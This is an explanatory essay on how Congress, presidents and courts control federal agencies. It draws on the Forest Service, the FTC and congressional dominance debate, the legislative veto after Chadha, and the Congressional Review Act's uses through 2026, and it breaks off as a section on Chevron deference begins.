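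Mohai's 1995 article introduces studies of budgets, harvests, staffing and lawsuits. Their evidence points to the courts and Congress as major causes of change in the Forest Service. Environmentalists, industry representatives and the heads of forestry schools agreed remarkably closely on how much the service had changed and why, but not on whether the change was good.

### Orders from Washington in 2025 and 2026

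The second Trump administration has tried to raise timber production through orders from above. In March 2025 the president ordered an expansion of logging on federal land. In April the agriculture secretary declared an emergency on more than half of national forest land, which allowed quicker approval of projects, and the service told its regions to plan for 25 percent more timber. Tom Schultz, the new chief, had managed state land in Idaho and worked for a timber company, but had never worked for the Forest Service. In July Congress required the service to increase its timber sales by at least 250 million board feet every year through 2034.

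A service that follows these orders is therefore doing what the current Congress has asked. The orders show that a president can set the agency's goals and appoint a chief who did not share its training. They are weaker evidence that a president can control work in the field, because staff still have to survey the land and prepare each timber sale, companies have to bid, and the planning and wildlife laws remain in force. The service also lost thousands of employees in 2025.

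On 31 March 2026 the Department of Agriculture announced a much larger change to the organisation Kaufman had studied. The US Forest Service's *Forest Service Reorganization* (2026) describes plans to move headquarters to Salt Lake City and adopt state-based leadership. The plan abolishes the regional offices, as Jones (2026) reports in *Forest Service Reorganization Faces Fire Test*, and may bring some decisions closer to governors and county officials. In July, Koshmrl (2026) reported in *Chief Tom Schultz details, defends largest Forest Service reorganization in a century* that hiring was under way and that the changes would take effect in the autumn.

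The administration could impose this structure without the agreement of the career staff, but it may make the field harder to control. Regional foresters supervised forests in several states and could approve or refuse local managers' proposals. A director responsible for one state will deal constantly with that state's politicians, and the old service transferred its rangers to prevent such ties. The current administration may not object if the directors share the president's politics, but a later president with different aims might find them less cooperative.

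The reorganisation is also closing 23 research stations in more than a dozen states, according to ABC News' *US Forest Service closing 23 research facilities as part of reorganization* (2026). Researchers had waited months to learn whether they would have to move, as OPB reported in *US Forest Service releases long-awaited restructuring plan* (2026). Thomas led the owl study from the research branch, outside the chain of command that ran from the chief to the rangers. With fewer such scientists, both the service and the courts would have less evidence from the agency's own research with which to question a timber target.

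## Whether Congress controls agencies it seldom watches: the Federal Trade Commission

Foresters and Congress both favoured timber sales for decades, so outsiders struggled to tell whether the Forest Service was following Congress or Congress was willingly deferring to it. The same problem arises with many other agencies, and scholars of Japan have had a similar argument about its ministries.

In the 1960s and 1970s, most scholars of the US Congress found that its committees held few oversight hearings, approved budgets and appointments with little discussion, and often knew little about the agencies' work. Many concluded that the agencies were out of control, but a committee has no reason to investigate an agency that already does what the committee wants.

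Suppose an agency sets a smoke limit of 60 and the committee that oversees it holds no hearings. The agency may have chosen 60 because the committee wants that limit and the agency fears punishment. Or the agency's own staff may like 60, and the committee happens to agree. Or the committee may want 40 and not have noticed. The lack of hearings fits all three explanations, so a better test is how the agency responds when a new committee wants 30. An obedient agency will move toward 30, while one that follows its own preferences will stay at 60 unless forced to move.

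In the early 1980s, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran thought they had found such a change in the history of the Federal Trade Commission. Their study became the main evidence for congressional dominance, the thesis that agencies follow the wishes of the congressional committees that oversee them, even when Congress seems inattentive.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

To control an agency it seldom watches, a committee must have some way to learn that the agency has misbehaved. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress look for misbehavior themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for complaints from people who dislike an agency's decision.

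McCubbins explains in *Abdication or Delegation?* that members have good reasons to prefer complaints to patrols. A patrol takes time and may turn up problems that no voter minds. A complaint comes from someone who cares about the problem, and the member can take credit for fixing it. Members also don't need to master the technical details, because even one who can't judge a safety standard can notice which firms and consumer groups are angry about it.

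Congress can control an agency through complaints only if the agency expects Congress to act on them. Weingast called the threat of punishment "the big club behind the door". Officials who know that Congress can cut their programmes or end their careers will try to avoid offending it, so Congress may rarely have to punish anyone.

Complaints can also be misleading. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) model how legislators learn from complaints, which depends partly on how hard it is to complain. If complaining costs nothing, everyone who loses from a decision will complain, and the committee learns little. If it requires expensive lawyers, a complaint is better evidence that something is wrong, but people who cannot afford lawyers will stay silent. How legislators will respond to a complaint is also uncertain. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know far less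 about when individual legislators decide to intervene than about the procedures that let them.

The older studies came before a large increase in congressional oversight that began in the mid-1970s (MacDonald 2023). *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) presents evidence suggesting that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. This weakens the premise that Congress seldom watches agencies, but it doesn't settle whether Congress controls them. A committee has most reason to hold hearings when an agency has ignored it, so frequent hearings may be a sign of weak influence.

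### A runaway agency?

The Federal Trade Commission enforces laws against unfair competition and deceptive selling. It had long been known for achieving little, and in 1969 a committee of the American Bar Association warned that unless the agency changed, it would have no reason to exist. In the 1970s it became far more ambitious. It sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, investigated used-car dealers, undertakers and opticians, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. By 1979 many people saw it as a textbook example of a runaway agency. The Senate held hostile hearings that September, and over the next two years Congress curbed the agency's powers.

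Weingast and Moran argue in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) that the commission had been doing what its overseers wanted. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, three consumer activists, Senators Warren Magnuson, Philip Hart and Frank Moss, were influential members of the subcommittee that oversaw it. They held hearings on subjects the commission later took up. Magnuson and Moss also spent years working for a 1975 law that confirmed the commission's power to write industry-wide rules. Many of the rules that later caused outrage were already in preparation, so they can hardly have surprised the senators. As late as 1977, Congress was criticising the commission for writing rules too slowly.

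In the same year Michael Pertschuk became the commission's chairman. He had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the law the commission now enforced. But his old allies had just lost control of the subcommittee. After the 1976 election it shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it the year before. Members' average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7.

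Weingast and Moran measured the senators' views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group that scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their votes. These ratings correctly predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes concerning the commission.

| Average liberal rating | 1977 | 1979 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee | 57 | 26 | −31 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 | −18 |
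| Whole Senate | 46 | 38 | −8 |

In their view, the new subcommittee was reversing the old one's policy, and its members found it convenient to blame the agency. The commission couldn't change course at once because it had many proceedings under way, and Pertschuk may also have been stubborn. If they are right, the commission had not drifted in the 1970s, and the fight of 1979 came mainly from a change in the legislature.

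### The caseload study

Weingast and Moran also tested their thesis on how the commission chose to divide its cases among the many laws it enforced from 1964 to 1976. They expected a liberal subcommittee to want more cases under the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose the cost of credit. They expected it to care less about two older kinds of case, those on the labelling of fur, wool and textiles and those under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses from price discrimination that favours larger rivals.

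The results fitted these predictions. When the subcommittee's rating was higher, truth-in-lending cases made up a larger share of the total and the older kinds of case a smaller share. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran (1983) present this as a test of whether the agency acts independently or Congress controls it, and conclude that Congress had systematic influence.

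The test is weaker than it sounds because it covers only thirteen years, and anything else that changed steadily over that time, such as public support for consumer protection, could produce the same correlations. Congress didn't pass the Truth in Lending Act until 1968, so the commission could bring no cases under it in the first years of the data. The three results also partly repeat one another, because the shares of all case types must add up to 100 percent. If truth-in-lending cases rise from 10 percent to 40 percent, the others must fall by a total of 30 points. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, the statistics had serious problems, and the two researchers redid them with Randall Calvert in 1986.

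The data also stop in 1976, just before the subcommittee changed, so they cannot show how the commission's cases responded to the new members, which would have been the most revealing evidence. The turnover after the 1976 election also cannot by itself explain the fall in the subcommittee's rating to 26, because the rating was still 57 in 1977, when the new members were already in place. Either the membership changed again by 1979 or the same senators began to vote differently.

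### Moe's critique

The political scientist Terry Moe published the fullest critique, *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"*, in 1987. He objected to the study's measures and causal argument, and said it gave too little weight to presidents and courts. The legal scholar Paul Chassy and the political scientist Robert Katzmann had earlier raised similar objections in letters to *Regulation*, the magazine that published the 1982 article. Their letters appear in *Politics and Economic Inefficiency*.

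The liberal ratings cover many subjects besides consumer protection. Chassy pointed out that Wendell Ford, who became the subcommittee's chairman in 1977, had a low rating but a good record on consumer issues and had firmly supported the commission. Counting cases is also a poor way to measure policy. The antitrust suit against Exxon, the most expensive in the commission's history, counts the same as a case about a mislabelled coat. When the commission began to write rules for whole industries, it brought fewer consumer cases while attempting much more.

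The new members of the Senate subcommittee may have been only one of several causes of the changes at the commission. Chassy attributed the fall in Robinson-Patman cases mainly to the departure of Paul Rand Dixon, an earlier chairman. Katzmann, who had written a book on the commission, stressed disagreements between its lawyers and economists and the professional standards of each group. He also complained that Weingast and Moran had ignored the House and relied mostly on that one subcommittee. Business lobbying was improving and the public was losing faith in regulation when the subcommittee changed.

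Weingast and Moran replied that professional standards change slowly and so cannot explain why the mix of cases varied from year to year. They agreed that officials were inventive and often took the lead, but argued that only the initiatives that pleased Congress survived. Their reply is a fair answer to Katzmann's point about professional standards but a weaker one to Chassy, because a new chairman can change an agency's cases quickly and may owe the job to the president.

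Presidential appointments seem to have started the commission's revival. Richard Nixon, a Republican, chose Caspar Weinberger and then Miles Kirkpatrick to lead it. *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* also credits the bar association's report, a similar report by followers of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, favourable press coverage and encouragement from Congress. Chassy added that Nixon's appointees had the most activist staff in recent memory and lobbied for stronger laws. The subcommittee approved of all this but had not chosen the people who did it.

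The commission's power also depended on the courts. A federal appeals court ruled that the commission could write general rules, and Congress confirmed this in 1975. If the court had ruled the other way, the commission would have needed a new law to do what the subcommittee wanted.

Moe's own research concerned the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions. *Interests, Institutions, and Positive Theory* (Moe 1987) presents the board's budget as a poor tool of control. It depended on a technical formula based on the expected number of cases, and both business and unions mostly wanted the board to work efficiently. They fought over its final decisions, which were unrelated to the budget. Threatening to cut it would therefore have given Congress little influence over the policies that mattered most.

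Congress's approval of a policy may not explain why the agency chose it. Moe, in a passage Whittington and Carpenter quote, wrote that control of this kind "may make legislators happy" without explaining much about why agencies act as they do. Whittington and Carpenter suggest that Congress often defers to a president or an agency with power of its own, as in Carpenter's account of autonomy.

### What survives of the thesis

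Weingast and Moran were right that a shortage of hearings is not evidence of an independent agency. Katzmann accepted this about the commission. He thought committees had paid it little attention for most of the 1970s because they believed it was performing well. Even Weingast and Moran's critics therefore give little support to the view that the commission spent the decade defying Congress.

The claim that the subcommittee dominated the commission is much harder to defend. If fear of punishment worked as well as the thesis requires, the commission would have changed course once the new senators' views were clear, and Congress would not have needed to punish it. Instead, the commission continued until Congress intervened. This shows that Congress could stop an agency it disliked, but not that the agency anticipated what Congress wanted.

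Even if the FTC obeyed the subcommittee, that would not be the same as obeying Congress, because the subcommittee was well to the left of the Senate as a whole for most of the period from 1966 to 1976. Weingast and Moran acknowledged this and thought it was the real problem. They opposed reforms such as more legislative vetoes because they expected these to strengthen the committees further.

Later versions of the theory gave the president a larger role. In *A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion*, Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast (1989) accept that agencies act with considerable independence in practice, and model policy implementation as a game among legislators, the chief executive and the agencies. This is closer to Moe's view than to the idea that a subcommittee is in charge.

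### Tests on more agencies

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven agencies through the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency and the start of Ronald Reagan's. They looked for changes after politicians appointed new leaders, altered budgets, passed laws, reorganised an agency or signalled displeasure in Congress. All seven agencies responded to political control, and new appointments had the largest effect.

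This is strong evidence against the idea that agencies ignore politicians. It only partly supports the theory of congressional dominance, because the president nominates an agency's leaders and the Senate confirms them. The years Wood and Waterman studied also favour appointments as an explanation, since Reagan replaced Carter's officials with people of very different views. Congress might have looked more important in a period when it changed hands but the presidency did not.

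Appointing an agency's head does not always secure control of the agency. In a 1988 article, Wood studied how the Environmental Protection Agency enforced the Clean Air Act under Reagan, who cut its budget and chose Anne Gorsuch, a critic of regulation, to run it. Wood found that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency with ample resources and a staff eager to use them. Such an agency can even move its enforcement in the direction opposite to what its superiors want. But an agency that defies the president may not be defying Congress. Many House Democrats wanted stricter enforcement, and the House held Gorsuch in contempt in 1982 for withholding documents.

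For *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014), Clinton, Lewis and Selin sent a survey to 6,690 federal executives and programme managers in 2007 and 2008 to try to detect influence that leaves no public trace. About a third replied, and 1,926 people in 128 agencies and bureaus completed it. Respondents rated how much influence congressional committees and the White House had over their agency's policy, and estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency. Subtracting the committees' rating from the White House's gave a score from −4, where Congress has all the influence, to +4, where the White House does.

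Congress tended to have less influence relative to the president when more committees were involved. An increase in the average number of committees from one or two to three or four was associated with a shift of 0.22 in the score toward the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The shift was smaller when comparing officials within the same agency, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The pattern held after Clinton and colleagues controlled for the agency's political leaning, the number of subjects it handled and its importance to President George W. Bush's agenda.

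They suggest that committees may disagree with one another, or that each may leave the hard work to the rest. In 25 of the 30 agencies they examined more closely, at least one committee was more liberal than the agency's career executives and at least one more conservative. An agency in that position can usually find a protector, as in the smoke-limit model. But the number of committees still mattered after they accounted for disagreement, which favours the second explanation, though they regard this evidence as weak.

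The survey measured perceptions while Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican president was finishing his second term. It also compared Congress with the president, so it doesn't show that Congress had little influence in absolute terms. Executives at independent commissions gave Congress much more weight than other executives did, by about 0.8 points on the same scale. The Federal Trade Commission is an independent commission, so Weingast and Moran had chosen an agency where Congress was likely to have more influence than usual.

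Christopher Berry and Jacob Gersen's *Agency Design and Political Control* (2017) looks instead at where agencies spend money, using records of about $25 trillion in federal spending outside defence from 1984 to 2007, broken down by agency and congressional district. Berry and Gersen compared each agency's spending in the same district over time. Simply comparing Democratic and Republican districts would be misleading because a housing department, for example, naturally spends more in cities, which tend to elect Democrats. If a district starts to receive more from the same agency after it elects a member of the president's party, politics is a likely reason.

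Districts did gain in this way, and they gained more from agencies where political appointees held a larger share of the top posts. When that share was 22 percentage points higher, the gain from joining the president's party was about 6.7 percentage points larger. The gain was not significant in agencies with the fewest appointees. Agencies with more Senate-confirmed appointees responded more to districts that joined the House majority, while those with more appointees whom the president could choose without Senate approval responded more to districts that joined the president's party.

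This last result is hard to explain unless appointees affect decisions, since a general tendency to favour powerful politicians would not produce both patterns. However, presidents choose where to put appointees, and the study concerns only the distribution of money. An agency may steer grants to a member's district while ignoring Congress on broader policy. Clinton and colleagues similarly argue that members of the many committees overseeing the Department of Homeland Security may be good at winning grants for their districts even if Congress as a whole has lost influence over the department.

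### How to tell obedience from neglect

A convincing test of congressional control would need overseers whose views change suddenly while the agency's staff and the president stay the same. The Federal Trade Commission case does not meet this condition, because the subcommittee changed in the same year as the president and the commission's chairman. The unexpected death of a committee chairman would allow a better test. Researchers could then compare the agency with similar agencies whose committees did not change, and follow decisions that officials can alter quickly, such as which firms to inspect.

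Researchers would also need the date of every hearing, threat and budget cut, including private warnings where possible. If the agency moved toward the new chairman's views before any of these, it was probably anticipating what Congress wanted. If it moved only afterward, Congress had control but had to act to exert it. If the agency did not change and nobody in Congress reacted, neglect would be the most likely explanation, provided there was good evidence that the new chairman wanted something different.

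*Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein 2018) comes close to such a test for one tool, the oversight hearing. It covers more than 14,000 "infractions", meaning agency actions that could have led to a hearing. Infractions that led to a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur than otherwise similar ones that did not. Committees were most likely to hold hearings when they could credibly threaten a new law, so some of these agencies might have backed down without a hearing. The comparison also misses infractions that agencies avoided for fear of a hearing, and these matter most to the thesis of congressional dominance.

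Feinstein recommends giving more committees overlapping responsibilities so that Congress will hold more hearings. Clinton and colleagues' results suggest that this could weaken Congress against the president. Both could be right if extra committees make Congress more likely to investigate a particular mistake but less able to agree on what the agency should do instead.

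## How Congress takes power back, from the legislative veto to the Congressional Review Act

Congress punished the Federal Trade Commission for straying from its wishes in the 1970s, whether or not the commission had done so. The fight centred on children's television. In 1978 the commission's staff suggested banning all television advertising to children too young to understand what an advertisement is for, and banning advertisements to older children for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth. A *Washington Post* editorial accused the commission of acting as a "national nanny". Advertisers, broadcasters and food companies lobbied Congress against the rule. They also sued to remove the chairman, Michael Pertschuk, from the proceeding because he had already spoken in favour of restrictions. They won before a trial judge and lost on appeal, but Pertschuk withdrew anyway.

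Congress then let the commission's temporary funding expire at the end of April 1980, while it was still working on a bill to limit the commission's powers. Agencies had usually kept working through such gaps, but a few days earlier the attorney general had advised that they must stop. The commission closed for one day, on 1 May.

President Carter signed the FTC Improvements Act later that month. It barred the commission from using unfairness as a ground for restricting children's advertising. The staff would have had to show that the advertisements were deceptive, which is much harder when an advertisement is truthful. The act also suspended the use of unfairness in new rules about other advertising, and kept the commission from studying the insurance business unless a congressional committee asked it to. Before proposing a major rule, the commission now had to publish an analysis of the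 costs, benefits and alternatives. The House and Senate could together veto any rule it issued, without the president's approval.

The commission became more cautious. In December 1980 it adopted a narrower definition of unfairness, based mainly on substantial injury to consumers, and in 1981 it dropped the children's advertising rule. It still issued a rule that year requiring used-car dealers to tell buyers about known defects. Dealers lobbied hard against the rule, and in May 1982 both chambers vetoed it by large margins. The courts soon held the veto unconstitutional, but when the commission reissued the rule in 1984, it left out the duty to disclose known defects.

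Fear of Congress may explain some of this caution, but Ronald Reagan's appointee James Miller, who chaired the commission from late 1981, also wanted less regulation. The 1980 act's procedural requirements outlasted both that fear and Miller's chairmanship. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the commission's rule on making subscriptions easier to cancel because the commission had skipped the preliminary analysis that the act requires.

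### The legislative veto

The used-car vote was a legislative veto, a device Congress had been writing into laws since 1932. It let Congress delegate a power and keep the right to cancel particular uses of it. Depending on the statute, canceling required a vote of one chamber, of both, or sometimes only of a committee. Weingast and Moran counted 193 statutes with legislative vetoes by 1982, and thought the vetoes had done little to improve the agencies concerned. They cited a 1977 study by Harold Bruff and Ernest Gellhorn, which found that the main effect was to strengthen committees.

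The case that ended the veto concerned Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born immigrant who had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge used a power that Congress had delegated to the attorney general to suspend his deportation because of the hardship it would cause. The law let either chamber overrule such a decision, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others.

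In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court reasoned that the House's vote was legislation because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and go to the president, and the vote had done neither. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that Congress would now have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving up control of the agencies. Two weeks later, the Court applied the ruling to Congress's two-chamber veto over Federal Trade Commission rules, which also bypassed the president.

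The smoke-limit model gives a rough measure of the loss. A higher number means a stricter limit. The law sets a limit of 40, the House wants 30 and the president wants 60. Moving the Senate from 50 to 45 makes the difference between the vetoes visible.

| What Congress can use against the agency | Who must agree | Strictest limit the agency can keep |
|---|---|---|
| One-chamber veto | House or Senate | 40 |
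| Two-chamber veto | House and Senate | 50 |
| New law | House, Senate and president | 60 |

The Senate, at 45, is equally far from 40 and 50, so it will join a two-chamber veto only if the agency sets the limit above 50. Once the president must also consent, the agency can set the limit as high as 60. In this example, *Chadha* let the agency move the limit 20 points further from what the House wanted if the House had held a one-chamber veto, and 10 points further if the veto had required both chambers.

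Congress did not entirely accept the ruling. The political scientist Louis Fisher counted more than 400 legislative vetoes enacted between 1983 and 2005. Most required an agency to get a committee's approval for actions such as moving money between programmes. These vetoes have no legal force, but an agency that ignores one may get less money or less flexibility in its next budget.

### How the Congressional Review Act works

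In 1996 Congress passed the Congressional Review Act, whose procedure complies with *Chadha* because the president takes part. Before a new rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* explains, the act defines "rule" broadly enough to include some guidance documents that never went through notice and comment. It excludes orders that settle individual cases and rules that apply only to particular parties.

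A member then has 60 calendar days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution of disapproval. The act sets the wording of the resolution, so Congress can reject a rule but cannot amend it.

Resolutions under the Congressional Review Act get a fast track in the Senate. Most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prevent a final vote by refusing to end debate. If a committee has not acted on a resolution after 20 days, 30 senators can bring it to the floor, where debate lasts at most ten hours and a simple majority decides. The Senate loses this fast track if it does not act within 60 of its own working days. The House has no equivalent procedure, but its majority party can schedule a vote when it likes.

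The resolution then goes to the president, like any other bill. If it becomes law, the rule is treated as if it had never taken effect. The agency may not issue another rule in "substantially the same" form, a phrase the act does not define, unless Congress passes a new law to authorise it. In 2017 a resolution overturned a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made oil and mining companies disclose payments to governments. An earlier law still required the commission to write such a rule, and it issued a different version in 2020. But the Labor Department has never replaced the first rule overturned under the act, a 2000 rule on injuries from repetitive work and heavy lifting.

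A president rarely signs a resolution overturning a rule made by his own appointees, so the Congressional Review Act matters mainly because of its look-back window. If Congress ends its yearly session before a rule has been under review for 60 working days, the review period starts again in the next session. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) points out that a new Congress can therefore overturn rules from the last months of the previous administration, with a new president ready to sign the resolutions.

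### Forty-three disapprovals

GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists every successful use by date, and the Congressional Research Service reports the same total as of 1 October 2026.

| Period | Actions overturned | President in office when the agency acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | Clinton |
| 2017–18 | 16 | Obama for 15, Trump for 1 |
| 2021 | 3 | Trump |
| 2025 | 22 | Biden |
| 2026, to 1 October | 1 | Biden |

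In 42 of the 43 cases, Congress overturned something done under an earlier president of the other party. The exception is a 2017 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that made it easier for customers to sue banks as a group. Trump was president by then, but the bureau's director was an Obama appointee whom he could not easily remove.

Congress has passed resolutions against a sitting president's agencies more often than the table suggests. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 resolutions that presidents had vetoed by the end of 2025, including 11 vetoed by Biden, and none of the 17 became law.

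Agencies submitted 91,730 final rules between March 1996 and June 2025, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Congressional Review Act*, and Congress had overturned 36 by then, or about one in 2,500. The foundation, which campaigns for wider use of the act, treats this as neglect. But the count leaves out rules that agencies changed or abandoned because they expected Congress to overturn them.

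There is some evidence that agencies plan around the act, mainly by changing when they finish a rule. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) examines all 22 disapprovals of that year. The Biden administration completed its most important environmental rules, including those on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants, before the look-back window opened in August 2024, so Congress could not use the act against them. Five of the 13 rules that Congress overturned in the usual way had come out late because of court-ordered deadlines, after outside groups had sued to make the agencies act. Those groups lost their rules, and the agencies lost the freedom to issue similar ones. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the article, ran the White House office that managed this timing, so he has a stake in the strategy it praises, though the dates are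 a matter of record.

### California's waivers and the land plans

The other nine disapprovals of 2025 involved actions that agencies had not sent to Congress as rules when they took them. Three were waivers for California. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own vehicle emission standards, but it lets the Environmental Protection Agency waive the ban for California, and other states may then copy California's standards. The agency had long regarded a waiver as an order deciding one state's request, but under Trump it relabelled the three Biden-era waivers as rules and submitted them to Congress.

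GAO had concluded in 2023 that such a waiver was not a rule, and repeated this in 2025. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's procedures, agreed. The Senate's Republican majority voted on the waivers under the fast track anyway, and Trump signed all three resolutions in June 2025. Democrats argued that this had weakened the filibuster, because a majority could now treat almost any executive decision as a rule. Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican committee chair, replied that similar cases would be "very, very rare", as Brugger (2026) reports in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*.

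In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more California waivers, the oldest from 2009. California sued, and on 2 September federal judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to restore the earlier position while the case continues. She objected that the agency "cannot say one thing to Congress" and ignore the consequences of reclassifying the waivers (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The administration appealed, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republicans supported the appeal in November (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

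The injunction is unusual because the act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Most courts take this to exclude any dispute about whether someone has followed the act. A few trial judges think it protects only what Congress does, and leaves agencies' actions open to challenge. In Howell's view, either the relabelling was itself a decision that a court can review, or the agency had sent Congress misleading reports (Mindock 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*).

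In December 2026 Congress also voted to overturn federal approvals for California's limits on emissions from harbour craft and ships (gCaptain, *Congress Votes to Roll Back California's Controversial Ship and Harbor Craft Emissions*, 2026). The Senate voted 51 to 46 to overturn the approval covering ships at berth, with two Republicans opposed (Incumbent, *H.J. Res. 210*, 2026).

The remaining six disapprovals of 2025 concerned federal land, mostly long-term plans governing where mining, drilling and grazing can take place. Republicans relied on GAO opinions, requested by members, that the plans were rules. The Senate started the 60-day clock when the *Congressional Record* published each opinion. The oldest plan dated from April 2022. In April 2026 Congress used the act to cancel a 2023 order that had closed part of a national forest in Minnesota to new mining.

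The argument for treating land plans as rules under the act is much stronger than the argument for waivers. A plan applies to everyone who uses the land and governs future decisions, which fits the act's definition of a rule. The office that Congress relies on for advice agreed. But the method has no obvious time limit. The review period begins only when an agency submits an action, so Congress can go back to unsubmitted actions from as early as 1996. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) advises agencies to protect themselves by submitting guidance and land orders when they issue them.

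Once the period for a fast-track vote has begun, its deadline still binds Congress. Utah's members of Congress missed the deadline for the plan for the Grand Staircase-Escalante monument, according to Llanes (2026, *Utah lawmakers have run out of time to fast-track scrapping Grand Staircase-Escalante's*).

Opponents of logging are also using the new interpretation. If land plans are rules, and a rule cannot take effect until the agency submits it to Congress, then hundreds of older plans may never have been valid. *Environmentalists Use Congress' Own Public-Land Loophole to Sue Over a Timber Sale* (McKean, 2026) describes an Oregon lawsuit that relies on Congress's precedent to challenge a timber sale. If the lawsuit succeeds, the same argument could threaten drilling and grazing permits that Republicans want to keep.

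### Riders and sunset clauses

Congress has two further tools that put the president in a weaker position. The first is a rider, a condition in a spending bill, such as a ban on using money to enforce a particular rule. The president can reject it only by vetoing the whole bill, which may shut down part of the government. Jason MacDonald argued in a 2010 article that such riders give congressional majorities more influence over agencies than scholars had recognised.

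Some riders have had clear effects. From fiscal year 1996 through 2001, Congress forbade the Department of Transportation to spend money on raising fuel economy standards, and the standard for light trucks stayed at 20.7 miles per gallon from the 1996 model year through 2004. Other riders have had effects well beyond what their wording required. A 1996 rider barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". It did not ban research on guns, but Congress also took away the amount the agency had been spending on that research, and the agency funded very little of it for the next two decades. Riders normally last only a year, so a majority that wants to keep one has to pass it again every year.

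A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless Congress renews it, so those who want to keep it have to act. In the original smoke-limit example, with the Senate at 50, the House could do nothing about a limit of 60 because the president would veto a correction. If the law is about to expire and the limit would fall back to 10, the House can refuse to renew it. The House wants 30, so it prefers 10 to anything above 50. The president prefers 50 to 10, and so has reason to accept a bill at 50 or below. The House recovers at least half of what it lost, though the agency may drift again if the new law leaves it the same freedom.

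A sunset clause is of little use against drift that most legislators do not know about. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the government obtain business records relevant to terrorism investigations, and the National Security Agency used this power to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. The provision expired on 1 June, and the next day a new law restored it without bulk collection. The deadline forced a decision, but Congress had renewed the provision several times before Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013.

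Routine expiry dates have done less to restore legislative control. Colorado adopted the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Legislatures mostly used them to abolish small boards and adjust larger agencies, and around a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took so much work. Congress often ignores its own deadlines, and in fiscal year 2024 it provided more than $500 billion for activities whose authorisation had expired.

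### Drift or the previous president?

Congress can disapprove a rule under the Congressional Review Act whether or not the agency has departed from its statute. Disapproval restores the policy that existed before the rule, which may be further from the law's purpose than the rule was. Suppose a statute lets an agency set the smoke limit, and the old limit is 10. The agency chooses 40 because the enacting coalition wanted that limit, so it has not drifted. After an election, the House wants 15, the Senate wants 22 and the president wants 20. All three are closer to 10 than to 40, so they disapprove the rule.

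The record looks much more like this example than like Congress correcting officials who departed from its intent. Even the one rule issued and overturned under the same president is a doubtful case of drift, since the 2010 law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau expressly allowed it to restrict the contract terms in question. With California's waivers, the agency itself asked Congress to overturn its earlier decisions. It could have tried to revoke them on its own, but a later administration could then have granted them again, which is harder under the ban on anything "substantially the same".

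Some of the 42 rules may also have gone further than the enacting Congress wanted. An outgoing administration has little to lose by stretching a statute, so a quick way to overturn such rules is useful. But Congress can use the act just as easily against a rule that does what the enacting Congress intended, and the act offers almost no protection against drift that the current president likes. Riders and sunset clauses work better against that kind of drift because the president needs the bill that carries the rider or renews the expiring law.

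GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes that Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. They can send President Trump resolutions against his own agencies' rules, but he can veto them, as Biden did. They will have more bargaining power when the government next needs funding.

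## How courts check agencies' readings of the law

Congress usually needs the president's consent to overturn a rule, but a court does not. Anyone the rule harms can sue, and judges can set the rule aside if it goes beyond the statute. In the original smoke-limit example, a judge who enforces the law can restore the limit of 40 after the agency moves it to 60, even though the president prefers 60.

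Now suppose the statute gives no number, and its wording could fairly mean anything from 30 to 60. If judges accept any reading in that range, an agency that wants 75 will choose 60. If judges decide for themselves which reading is best, they may choose the 40 that the enacting coalition intended. But they may also choose 30, by mistake or because they dislike regulation, and the House will then block any correction, so a judge's error can be as hard for Congress to reverse as an agency's.

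Deference is a court's acceptance of an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. American courts have changed their rules on it several times.

### Chevron and the word "source"

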